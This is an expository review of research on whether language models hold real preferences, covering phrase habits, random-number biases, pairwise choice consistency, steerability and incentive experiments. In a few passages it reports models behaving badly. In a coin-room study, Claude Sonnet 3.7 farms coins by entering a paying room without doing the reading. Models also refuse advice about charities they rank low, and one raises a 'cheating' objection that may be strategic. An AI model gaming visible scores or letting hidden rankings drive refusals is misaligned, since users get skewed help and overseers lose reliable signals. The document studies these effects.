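Even if raters did cause the overuse, they may not have preferred the words themselves. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Raters would then have been rewarding apparent quality, and "underscore" would have become more common as a side effect, as goblins did when playfulness was rewarded. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues propose would not have favoured "nuanced", because the base model hardly ever used it.

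### "Not X, but Y"

Many readers now take it as a sign of machine writing when a text denies one description and then offers a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) takes its title from the classical term for a speaker's self-correction. It compares, by genre, how often the pattern appears per 10,000 words in human texts and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude.

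| Genre | Human texts | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The models used the pattern more than twice as often as people in speeches, but about a sixth as often in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and Boggia notes that neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

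His detector may also miscount. When he checked an Italian version by hand, 82 per cent of what it flagged in model text was real self-correction, compared with 17 per cent in human text, where it mostly caught ordinary uses of "but". If the English version has the same flaw, the real rates in informal answers would be about 1.4 for humans and 1.1 for models, which is hardly a gap. In speeches the gap would widen, to roughly 2.5 for humans and 27 for models. The evidence that models overuse self-correction in speeches is therefore stronger than the evidence that they underuse it in casual answers.

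Boggia attributes the overuse mainly to promotional writing in the training data and to raters who reward emphatic prose, but he calls this an inference and made no comparison with a base model. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying the cause by studying the Mandarin version of the phrase. They collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models, which used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers.

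The researchers also checked whether each use was needed. If a user has said that a faster processor didn't help, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" rules out a cause the user had considered. If nobody has mentioned the processor, it rejects an idea no one held. Of 307 uses in model answers, 52.8 per cent were correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3 per cent of 33 human uses. Another language model assigned the labels, and the researchers audited them.

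To test how reward models score the phrase "not X, but Y", the researchers edited answers so that only the phrase changed, a control that OpenAI's goblin audit lacked. One edit reordered it as "Y, not X". Where the phrase was unneeded, three of five reward models preferred the original in 68 to 77 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Two language models acting as judges favoured the phrase about equally whether or not the context called for it. One judge called a sentence about Lionel Messi's World Cup title "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it for its passion.

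The phrase also became more common at the expected stages of training. In all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined, it was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model, and in the two families with a DPO version it was more frequent again after DPO. In two public preference datasets, the answers that raters or judges chose contained it 14.7 and 26.5 per cent more often than the answers they rejected. But ten of the twelve open models still used it less than about half as often as the human writers did. The published data push the phrase's frequency up, as expected, but not close to the commercial models' rates.

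*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found "rather than" seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. When models wrote such papers from a title and an abstract, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used the phrase in every paper, and three Claude models used it in nearly every one. GPT-4o used it no more than the 2019 papers did. Neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning increased its use in Tülu 3 8B, an open model tested after each stage of tuning.

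They report that raters and open reward models favour the construction, and conjecture that judging responses one at a time rewards a careful-sounding contrast without penalising its repetition. The same argument was made about random numbers, but here it applies within a single document. Public preference data can't fully explain the habit, though, if a model trained on such data doesn't acquire it. The difference probably comes from something the companies haven't published, and the goblin case suggests two candidates, a narrow reward signal and the reuse of model output as training text.

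### Habits that depend on the occasion

Overuse of the phrase "not X, but Y" varies by genre. Boggia found no excess in encyclopedic prose or casual answers, though both offer plenty of places to use it. This rules out the simplest version of the preference view, since a model that liked the phrase for its own sake would probably overuse it wherever it fits.

Variation alone can't show that there is no preference, since someone who loves puns may still avoid them at funerals. The model could also have a different preference, for sounding impressive when a request calls for persuasion. That fits the table better, but it makes the phrase a means of sounding impressive rather than the thing the model prefers. The sharpened-distribution view fits the table without revision. A prompt for a speech elicits the kind of text in which the phrase was already common, and tuning makes it more common there.

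How a model uses a favoured phrase can also change within a single task. Zamaraeva and colleagues put each model-written paper through a simulated review and had the model revise it. They examined uses of "rather than", some of which play down the writer's own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". These disclaimers rose from 11 per cent of the uses examined in Claude's first drafts to 23 per cent after revision, and from 6 to 26 per cent for GPT-6-sol. Reviews that complained of overclaiming could explain the rise, though the researchers didn't test this. They also found that telling a model to be honest makes it use "rather than" more, which suggests that the phrase is partly a by-product of training models to be careful.

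The habit is also easy to suppress. When Boggia added one line asking for affirmative phrasing, the pattern fell by 72 per cent in Italian speeches and 70 per cent in argumentative essays. The two larger Claude models stopped using it entirely. This makes a strong preference less likely, but it doesn't distinguish a mild preference from a tic, because a person with a mild preference would also comply with such a request.

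A model that kept the contrast and changed only its form would be more telling. GPT-6-sol mostly did not do this when it revised papers based on abstracts from 2026. "Rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, but Zamaraeva and colleagues followed individual sentences through revision and found that a "rather than" that disappeared seldom came back in another form. Most of the new contrasts were in other sentences.

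## Does a favoured answer survive a change in the question?

Short answers are easier to test than phrases. A researcher can ask a model to choose between 42 and 57, reverse their order, write them as words, or let the model decline to choose, and check whether it still picks 42.

If a model's habit of answering 42 is only a sharpened output distribution, there is no reason to expect it to keep choosing 42 when the question changes. A reworded request is a new prompt with its own distribution, so its most probable answer can be different. The position of an option, the letter beside it and the format of the reply are also part of the prompt, and any of them can decide the answer. If the model prefers 42, it should choose 42 in either position, in digits or in words, and when asked directly which number it likes better. It would also have a reason to choose 42 over "no preference", although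 a weak preference might not be enough.

A favourite that survives all these changes still fits both views, because training can install a habit broadly enough to cover many wordings.

### Asking for a random answer

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several kinds of random answer, 200 times each. They then repeated three of the requests and ruled out the favoured answer to each by name.

| Request | Favoured answer | Share | Favoured answer after the ban | Share |
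|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 37 | 52% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 3 | 71% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | K | 16% |

The model never gave a forbidden answer. If a ban deletes one answer and rescales the others, 37 must have made up about 12 per cent of the number answers before the ban, and K about 8 per cent of the letter answers. Those shares are plausible, so the results can be explained without assuming the model has a second favourite. When G was banned, 22 of the other 25 letters came up, and none made up more than 16 per cent of the answers.

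In another test, the researchers told the model to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. Without any percentages it had always answered A, but this apparent liking for A disappeared when the prompt gave B the larger share. The 70/30 instruction should have lowered the odds in favour of A, but it raised them from about 665 to 1 to about 2.5 million to 1.

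GPT-4o understood target distributions such as a 70/30 split but did not reproduce them when asked for one answer at a time. Its total variation distance from the target, averaged over five tasks, was 0.03 when the researchers asked for the distribution itself, as a list of 20 answers or a set of probabilities, and 0.52 when they asked for one answer per call. They tried seven corrections to the one-answer request, such as naming the bias, telling the model its past answers, and showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. The best correction reduced the distance only to 0.43. Another had the model draw a number between 0 and 1 and then look up which answer it stood for. On a task with five equally likely answers, the numbers it drew bunched around the middle and never fell below 0.12 or rose above 0.87, so its answers were still skewed.

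The gap probably arises because a model writing a list can use its earlier entries to choose the next one, so a 2 becomes more likely after several 1s in a row. In separate calls the model can't see its earlier answers, so the proportions are right only if its probabilities for a single answer are right.

These results show that the model failed to follow an instruction. Whether it has a preference is a separate question, because a request for a random number asks it to be indifferent. People can draw lots fairly even if they love the number 42, and they can be bad at inventing random numbers without having a favourite. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 28 per cent of 1,770 people named 7 when asked for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. That is nearly three times the share expected by chance, but it would be odd to conclude that a quarter of the population is fond of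 7. Similarly, GPT-4o's choice of 42 is almost no evidence that it has a preference, and its failure to randomise is no evidence that it lacks one. The swap of A and B is better evidence, and it counts against a preference for A.

### Asking for a favourite

The obvious experiment is to ask one model for a random number and for its favourite number, both from the same range. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Also asking for the number the model likes least would make the test stronger. If the model answered 42 all three times, the likely explanation would be that any request for a number makes 42 a probable answer.

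Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, leave out the word "random" and ask for "a number between 1 and 30". They define a preference as the way a model spreads its probability over equally valid answers in a given context, so such a preference need not survive a change of context. Qwen3-4B put 79 per cent of its probability on 17, and the larger Qwen3-8B split its probability between 15 (53 per cent) and 17 (47 per cent). Ansari, however, had found that Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of almost 96 per cent over the same range. The two studies began the model's reply differently and scored the answers by slightly different rules, and differences of this kind were enough to turn a near-certain favourite into a near-tie.

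Raising the upper limit from 30 to 40 had a larger effect. Among the rewordings that qualified for this test, Qwen3-4B named 17 in only 2 per cent of its replies, although 17 was still a valid answer. A model with a fixed ranking that puts 17 above every other number up to 30 should switch only to one of the ten added numbers. Switching off a single neuron brought 17 back to 77 per cent of replies.

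The language of the prompt also matters. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), models gave the most varied numbers when prompted in Japanese, partly because of one model, DeepSeek-R1. More variety doesn't necessarily mean a different favourite, but a person who likes 7 would normally like it just as much in another language.

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two things they preferred. They drew 200 numbers between 0 and 999, paired them, and put each pair to five models in both orders and in 50 wordings. The larger number won 70 to 79 per cent of the time in every model, and prime numbers won 60 to 73 per cent of their contests with other numbers. For comparison, the researchers scored three arbitrary orderings of the numbers in the same way, and the number ranked higher won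 41 to 55 per cent of the time.

The preference for large numbers doesn't match what models do when asked for a random number. GPT-4o's 42 is below the middle of its range, and tuned models almost never name the top number. If the preference holds for numbers up to 100, models would usually choose 57 or 73 over 42. The preference for primes is a better match, since the common picks 7, 17 and 37 are all prime, though 42 is not. The models and ranges differ between these studies, so the comparison only suggests that a model's usual "random" number may not be the one it would choose if asked which it prefers.

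Some apparent preferences depended on the order of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first 82 per cent of the time, so its answers are weak evidence of which names it prefers unless they are averaged over both orders. GPT-5 Mini had the opposite bias with the names of fictional cities, choosing the first one only 39 per cent of the time. Small changes in wording also strengthened or weakened particular preferences. Blumer and colleagues suggest that asking which item the model would "select first" might make it favour items near the start of the alphabet, but they could see no reason for most such shifts.

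More serious questions show the same instability. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions of principle with their choices in specific cases. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers that followed a given principle changed by 37 percentage points on average. Some of that change is reasonable, because a belief about people in general can differ from a choice made in character. For example, one general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the specific version casts the model as a man called Peter and asks which of two women he likes.

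### Letting the model decline to choose

Forced choices, like those in *Utility Engineering*, hide how strong a preference is. At temperature zero, a model answers A whether it gives that option a probability of 51 per cent or 99.9 per cent.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority when they conflict, and also allowed the answers "equally" and "it depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of replies were neutral. A forced choice would have produced a full ranking of the 16 values even from a model that had no firm view on any pair.

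The researchers then compared each model's stated ranking with its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose an answer to both the abstract questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline the abstract questions and the researchers based the ranking only on its decisive answers. So some of the stated preferences did predict choices in the dilemmas, but forced answers to the other questions had hidden this. When models could decline in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained to give a reliable ranking.

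However, a neutral reply doesn't prove indifference. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness outranks privacy. It is also typical of tuned assistants, so a model that gives it every time may have collapsed onto a cautious reply. All five wordings of the abstract question listed the neutral answers third and fourth, so a model that tended to pick later options would also have been counted as neutral. The results are therefore better evidence that forced rankings can be artificial than that the models have no preferences.

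The method would be easy to apply to small habits. A researcher could offer 42, 57 and "no preference", and vary the position of the third option. If a model chose 42 only when it had to choose a number, it would be hard to say that it cared about 42 at all.

### Why repeating the question proves little

A collapsed model repeats itself whatever caused the collapse, so its consistency alone doesn't show that its answers reflect real preferences.

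Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer survey questions as each of them. They ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each at temperature 1, and in 57 of the combinations all 50 answers were identical. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place of the description in the prompt raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, from 9 per cent of its maximum to roughly a third. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. An answer that had looked stable could therefore depend on how the question listed the options.

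### Questions that could contradict one another

Asking a model different questions about the same few options is more informative than repeating one question. If a model chooses between 42 and 57, then 57 and 17, then 42 and 17, there are eight possible patterns of answers.

| 42 or 57 | 57 or 17 | 42 or 17 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 57 | 42 | 42, 57, 17 |
| 42 | 57 | 17 | None (cycle) |
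| 42 | 17 | 42 | 42, 17, 57 |
| 42 | 17 | 17 | 17, 42, 57 |
| 57 | 57 | 42 | 57, 42, 17 |
| 57 | 57 | 17 | 57, 17, 42 |
| 57 | 17 | 42 | None (cycle) |
| 57 | 17 | 17 | 17, 57, 42 |

In the second row, 42 beats 57, 57 beats 17, and 17 beats 42, so no ranking fits. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair of numbers and a model always gave those answers, it would be perfectly repeatable, yet on average a quarter of the sets of three numbers would form a cycle like this. With ten numbers there are 45 pairs, and answers fixed this way would form a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts.

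Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test with 200 films and eight models from four companies. They asked each model "Which of these two films do you prefer?" 20,000 times at temperature zero. When they repeated a question ten times, the models gave their majority answer 96 to 100 per cent of the time on average, which shows little for the reasons above. The cycles are much more informative. Only 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of the sets of three films formed a cycle, although they deliberately paired many films of similar rank, where cycles are most likely. A simulated noisy chooser with the same fitted scores as each model produced cycles in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent of the sets.

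The models were not perfectly consistent, because they produced some cycles, and a model that always picked the film with the higher fixed score would produce none. Jee and Shaw randomised the order of the two films in each question, so a bias towards one position could explain some of the cycles.

The film rankings also changed little when the question was reworded. Asking which film the model preferred, which it liked more and which was closer to its taste gave rankings with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models tested. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a very different ranking, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.31. A person with their own tastes could also prefer a slow Bengali classic but recommend something lighter to strangers.

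But a ranking with few cycles need not reflect a preference, as the loaded die example showed. In Jee and Shaw's analysis, the strongest predictor of a film's position was its average user rating on IMDb. Critically acclaimed films that few people had paid to see were also chosen over commercial hits in 66 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. A language model is in a similar position to someone who has read thousands of reviews but never watched a film. That person could give equally consistent answers by recalling which films people praise.

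The training text is therefore a plausible source of the shared ranking, but it probably does not fully explain it. User ratings and the films' fame, age and type together accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the scores. The rest could come from quirks of particular models, or from aspects of a film's reputation that these measures miss. Jee and Shaw suggest that future work show models plot summaries without titles, which would test how much the scores depend on reputation. Invented films would be a stricter test, since nobody has reviewed them.

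### A bias that survives eight rewordings

Habits that hardly anyone would call preferences can also pass a rewording test. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for sequences of 20 fair coin flips. In a real sequence, each flip differs from the previous one half the time. People who invent sequences switch about 60 per cent of the time, and the models usually switched too often as well.

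The researchers then described the same random process in eight ways, including die rolls, random strings of bits, steps to the left or right, and assigning patients to a treatment or control group. All six models they tested switched too often in every version. Llama 3.1 switched 80 per cent of the time when assigning patients.

The models may be producing what people think randomness looks like. They could instead like variety, but the first explanation is simpler. They were probably not copying old coin flips, because the researchers searched 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web text, and found no sequence of ten or more flips. Written sequences of clinical assignments switched only about a third of the time, so the models' excess switching was not copied from those either. Tuned models seem to have this habit whenever someone asks for a random sequence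 of two outcomes.

All eight versions asked for the results as the letters H and T, separated by spaces. When the researchers asked for the letters without spaces, Llama 3's rate of switching fell from 65 to 38 per cent, which is below chance. Its tendency to switch too often had held across eight changes of subject, but it reversed when the answer format changed.

The models' tendency to start with heads was less stable. One Qwen model started 47 per cent of its sequences with heads when the prompt mentioned heads first, and 91 per cent when it mentioned tails first. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 76 to 50 per cent. People also respond to the order and, like GPT-3.5, start with heads more often when the prompt mentions heads first.

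A favoured answer that survives a change of wording therefore shows that the habit is general, but not that it is a preference. Evidence of a preference would have to show that the model responds to the thing it supposedly prefers. A person who preferred alternating sequences, for example, would presumably still prefer them written without spaces.

### Steering a model away from its default

Another way to change the question is to ask the model for the less favoured answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default, which it gives when nobody specifies a point of view, from its steerability, its ability to adopt another point of view on request. A model can have a very narrow default and still be easy to steer. For example, a helpful assistant that suggests a meat dish should change its suggestion when it learns that the user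 is vegan.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, using only multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Early in training, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which were left out of the training set. They also leaned the same way when answering in their own words. This leaning survives changes of subject and format far better than the answer 42 survives a new upper limit when a model is asked for a random number. Defenders of the preference view have this sort of broad disposition in mind, and ordinary training on one-sided examples was enough to produce it.

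At first the models could still adopt the other side when a prompt told them to. With more training they increasingly kept to the trained side whatever the prompt requested. To test whether the models couldn't follow the instruction or wouldn't, the researchers asked each one which of the two answers expressed a given point of view, without asking it to take that view. A model that could comply but wouldn't should identify the right answer, then choose the other one when told to take the view. In most cases where a model didn't follow the prompt, it also identified the wrong answer, and the pattern that looks like refusal was much less common.

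The researchers then gave the final versions of Llama 3.1 a little more training on the identification questions alone. Identification and steering both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the default changed little. This makes it unlikely that the models had refused instructions to change their answer because they valued it, since practice at telling the answers apart would not obviously remove that motive.

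These numbers make the "can't" explanation look more secure than it is. The identification question had the same multiple-choice format as the training questions, so a heavily trained model might have kept picking the trained side's answer without registering that the question had changed. It would then fail the test even if it still had the knowledge. The quick recovery fits this reading, as does the finding that some models that could no longer choose the other side's answer could still argue for that side in their own words. The identification and steering prompts also had similar wording, so practice on one may have directly helped with the other. Under either explanation, the models' persistence looks more like an overlearned response than a defence of something they valued.

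## Does a favoured answer motivate anything else the model does?

The experiments so far looked at what a model chose when asked to choose. A preference that motivates the model should also affect how it does other tasks. If a child tidies a bedroom much better for a trip to the zoo than for a trip to the dentist, the parent learns what the child wants without asking. Researchers can test a language model the same way by finding out which outcomes it ranks highly, offering one as the reward for good work on an unrelated task, and checking whether the work improves.

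### Working for a favourite outcome

Zhou and Ackerman ran this incentive test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted each model's rankings separately for four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people from a given country, saving animals of a given species, and enacting a given policy. The rankings were sensible in obvious ways. Saving more members of a group nearly always ranked above saving fewer, and on the species list DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 humans highest and saving one jellyfish lowest.

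The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and English translations of Chinese passages. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote two entries from prompts that were identical except for the promised outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes, and they could call a tie.

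Entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is about chance (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

This result would mean little if the models always wrote equally well or the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, so the researchers varied other parts of the prompt while keeping the same tasks and judges.

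| Entry whose wins are counted | Entry it competed against | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Direct request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful reward | No reward mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
| High-ranked reward | Ordinary good cause (a children's hospital) | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

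The request for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed the writing in ways that don't depend on the judges' taste, such as making essays about 17 words longer, with rarer words. High-ranked rewards produced no comparable changes.

### What the null result rules out

The models had room to improve, since a plain request made them write better essays, and the judges noticed the difference. The favoured rewards still had no effect when the researchers switched on the models' reasoning for the essay task. They also had no effect on a set of programming problems with checkable answers, which models solved 57.7 per cent of the time when offered a high-ranked reward, 59.5 per cent for a low-ranked one and 57.3 per cent for none.

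The two rewards also don't seem to have been too close together in the models' rankings to make a difference, because the win rate didn't rise reliably as the gap in scores widened. It was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, but this may not show that favoured rewards motivate the models. The lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, and a model might write worse for such causes, as it did for harmful ones, without writing any better for the causes it ranked highest.

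The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. Any average benefit from a favoured reward must be small in these models and tasks.

However, the rewards were hypothetical, and the models may not have expected a sponsor to save any pandas. A person who cares about pandas might not work harder for a promise that seemed hypothetical either. The effect of the harmful rewards shows that the models processed the sentence about the sponsor, but they could have reacted to it without believing it. Developers train models to avoid harmful requests, and that training alone could make the writing worse when a prompt mentions a harmful cause.

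To separate these explanations, the prompt could say that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause if the model's entry *loses*. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while a model that only reacts to the mention of the harmful cause should write worse again. Zhou and Ackerman don't report such a version. The same reversal would also improve the test of favourites, because a model that wanted the pandas saved should write worse if only a losing entry would save them.

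Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that writes better when told to try harder may just be doing as it's told. The comparison shows that quality can change and that judges can detect the change, but not how much a desire of ordinary strength would affect quality.

The result is only indirect evidence about small habits, since a weak preference would probably not improve an essay either. If training creates motivation, the model may be motivated by what the training rewarded rather than by what sounds important. Nobody trained these models by rewarding them whenever lives were saved, but OpenAI did reward outputs that contained goblins. So a model that isn't motivated by saving a thousand lives could still be motivated by a favourite number.

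### Advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues looked for effects in more places and found some. They tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers on 72 possible recipients of donations. The models ranked the recipients consistently, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the ranking built from a model's pairwise choices and the one it wrote out directly. The models could also put the names in alphabetical order when asked, and that order was unrelated to the preference ranking.

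In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice correlated with the models' preference rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When a model had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also more often refused to give advice when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

The task results were mixed. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would let the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent, about 64 extra correct answers in 9,427. One model showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no reliable relationship. On harder tasks that required several steps and tools, the researchers found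 no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

The donation advice is the most impressive of these results and also the easiest to explain without motivation. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so whatever makes a model name a charity in reply to the first could make it name the same charity in reply to the second. The answers can still differ, as the film rankings in the previous section showed. But the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to answer with its own ranking.

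Refusals are further from the original question, so they are slightly better evidence. A model that disliked an organisation might well decline to help anyone choose it. But some organisations may be more controversial, and training could teach a model both to rank them low and to avoid advising on them. Refusals were most frequent when both options ranked low, which would happen whether the model wanted to keep money away from both or had learned to avoid contentious subjects.

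On the reading questions, one model was more likely to object that answering would be cheating when the winnings would go to a recipient it ranked low, which looks more like strategy. A person who did this would be hiding their real reason, but a model's objection and its low ranking could both come from associations with the recipient's name. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and didn't test for concealment, and they think learned associations probably explain their results.

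A researcher could test for motivation by posing as a user who has already chosen a charity the model ranks low and asking for help with the tax form. A model that wanted the money to go elsewhere would have a reason to suggest another charity. The model's slanted advice matters even without such a motive, because users who ask where to give get the same answer either way.

### Paying to keep a favourite subject

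None of these studies offered a model a favoured word, joke or number as a reward. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) came closest in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, which started from subjects that models kept raising. They wanted to find out whether a language model's welfare, if it has any, can be measured, and reasoned that satisfied preferences would be part of that welfare.

The researchers asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times for each of three wordings of the question. In Sonnet 4's answers to one wording, "consciousness" came up as a keyword 80 times. They then put each model in a simulated building with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects. The others had programming problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. The model first toured the rooms and then moved around freely.

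In some sessions, the researchers introduced coins after the model had read four letters. In one condition, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room of criticism cost 2. In another, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20. The table shows the share of letters each model read from its favourite room, where 25 per cent would indicate no preference.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
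|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

When no coins were involved, the two Claude 4 models chose to read about the same subjects they raised when free to say anything. Sonnet 3.7 also had recurring subjects, but showed almost no preference for reading about them.

Tagliabue and Dung think the price results still indicate a strong preference, because a buyer facing a tenfold difference in price should almost stop buying. But they acknowledge that the coins had no stated use. The models also started with 200 coins, and the fee was for entering the room, so a single payment of 20 coins would have covered all 20 favourite letters.

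The shares also include the four letters read before the coins appeared. Under the reward scheme, Opus 4 read about 11 letters per session on average, so more than a third of its reading came before the coins could affect it. It usually went to its favourite room first, which would raise that room's final share even if the coins had a large effect later. Counting only the letters read after the coins appeared would be a fairer test.

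Coin collecting is the behaviour in this study that most resembles pursuing a goal. Sonnet 3.7 discovered that it could go in and out of the room that paid the most without reading anything, and it collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, though nobody had told it to. The models may have learned to maximise any visible score, which would be a far stronger tendency than their interest in consciousness. Opus 4 sometimes did the same, but in one session it stopped visiting rooms and wrote that it had to resist the temptation.

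The verbal tests were less stable. Tagliabue and Dung adapted a 42-statement questionnaire on human wellbeing, which gives totals from 42 to 294, and asked each question in a separate call. Opus 4 scored about 178 on average, but between 194 and 204 whenever the prompt included something irrelevant, such as an instruction to put the reply in a code block or to dislike cats. Its answers were consistent within each version of the prompt, so they weren't random, but a score that changes with irrelevant instructions can't tell us much about a lasting state. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare.

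### What models do when their choices have consequences

In the essay competition, a model could affect the outcome only by writing better. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instead had models play games in which each choice directly determined who got what. They compared the play with the same models' answers on 15 tests of concern for other people and the environment, ten of them established and five they designed themselves.

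The three games are social dilemmas. In the public goods game, for example, each of two players gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to its owner but adds more than one to the players' combined earnings. Contributions can also help or harm the environment. The model plays against a program, and the prompt describes that program's strategy.

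The researchers described what a player values with the formula

U = θ_m · [(1 − θ_a)·X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E

where X is the player's own earnings, Y the partner's, and E the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env measure how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment, and θ_a measures altruism. Suppose that a choice costs the player four tokens and gives the partner six, and that only money matters. With θ_a at 0.5, the choice is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 6 = 1, so the player should make it. With θ_a at 0, it is worth −4.

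A model might also contribute little because it plans badly or repeats its last move. The researchers therefore made the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·q + b·R), with further terms for short-sighted planning and random lapses. Here q is the value of the action under the formula above, and R is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise. A large β means the player's choices follow q closely. The b term separates habit from preference, since a large b means the player tends to repeat its last action whatever the value.

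On the 15 tests, all three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) valued the partner's earnings about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings and much less to the environment. This gap between the tests and the games remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In every game, the models also earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

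Unlike in the essay competition, a model that cared about its partner could act on that here without extra effort, by choosing a different number. So a limit on how hard models can try can't explain why the elicited preferences didn't carry over to this task.

In the games, the models' play does look somewhat goal-directed. Muse and Qwen did well for themselves in the public goods game, while their partners did badly. In a game where low contributions risked a collective loss, a model protecting its own tokens could also protect its partner's, and partners earned more. Concern for its own earnings fits a model's play in both games, although it calls for different actions in each. But the prompt supplies the tokens and the rules, which could easily lead a model to play for a high score, much as Sonnet 3.7 did with its coins.

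The formula doesn't account for a model having a favourite number. Players chose a whole number from 0 to 10, and tuned models asked for a random number in that range often say 7. If that habit carries over to the games, a model might contribute seven tokens and look generous. Labelling the options with letters instead of numbers would show whether it does.

Abels and colleagues also found that a description fitted to a model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another well. This would support the idea of stable preferences, but the models were instructed to adopt a particular set of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The instructions were the same in every game, so the consistency may come from obeying them.

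### Models that report being motivated

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do a wide range of tasks. The ratings were stable when the researchers repeated the question. The models rated programming tasks high and counting from one to a billion low.

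When told to carry out one of two tasks, the models tended to choose the one they had rated higher in a separate session. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model. The researchers conclude that models behave as if they have motivation.

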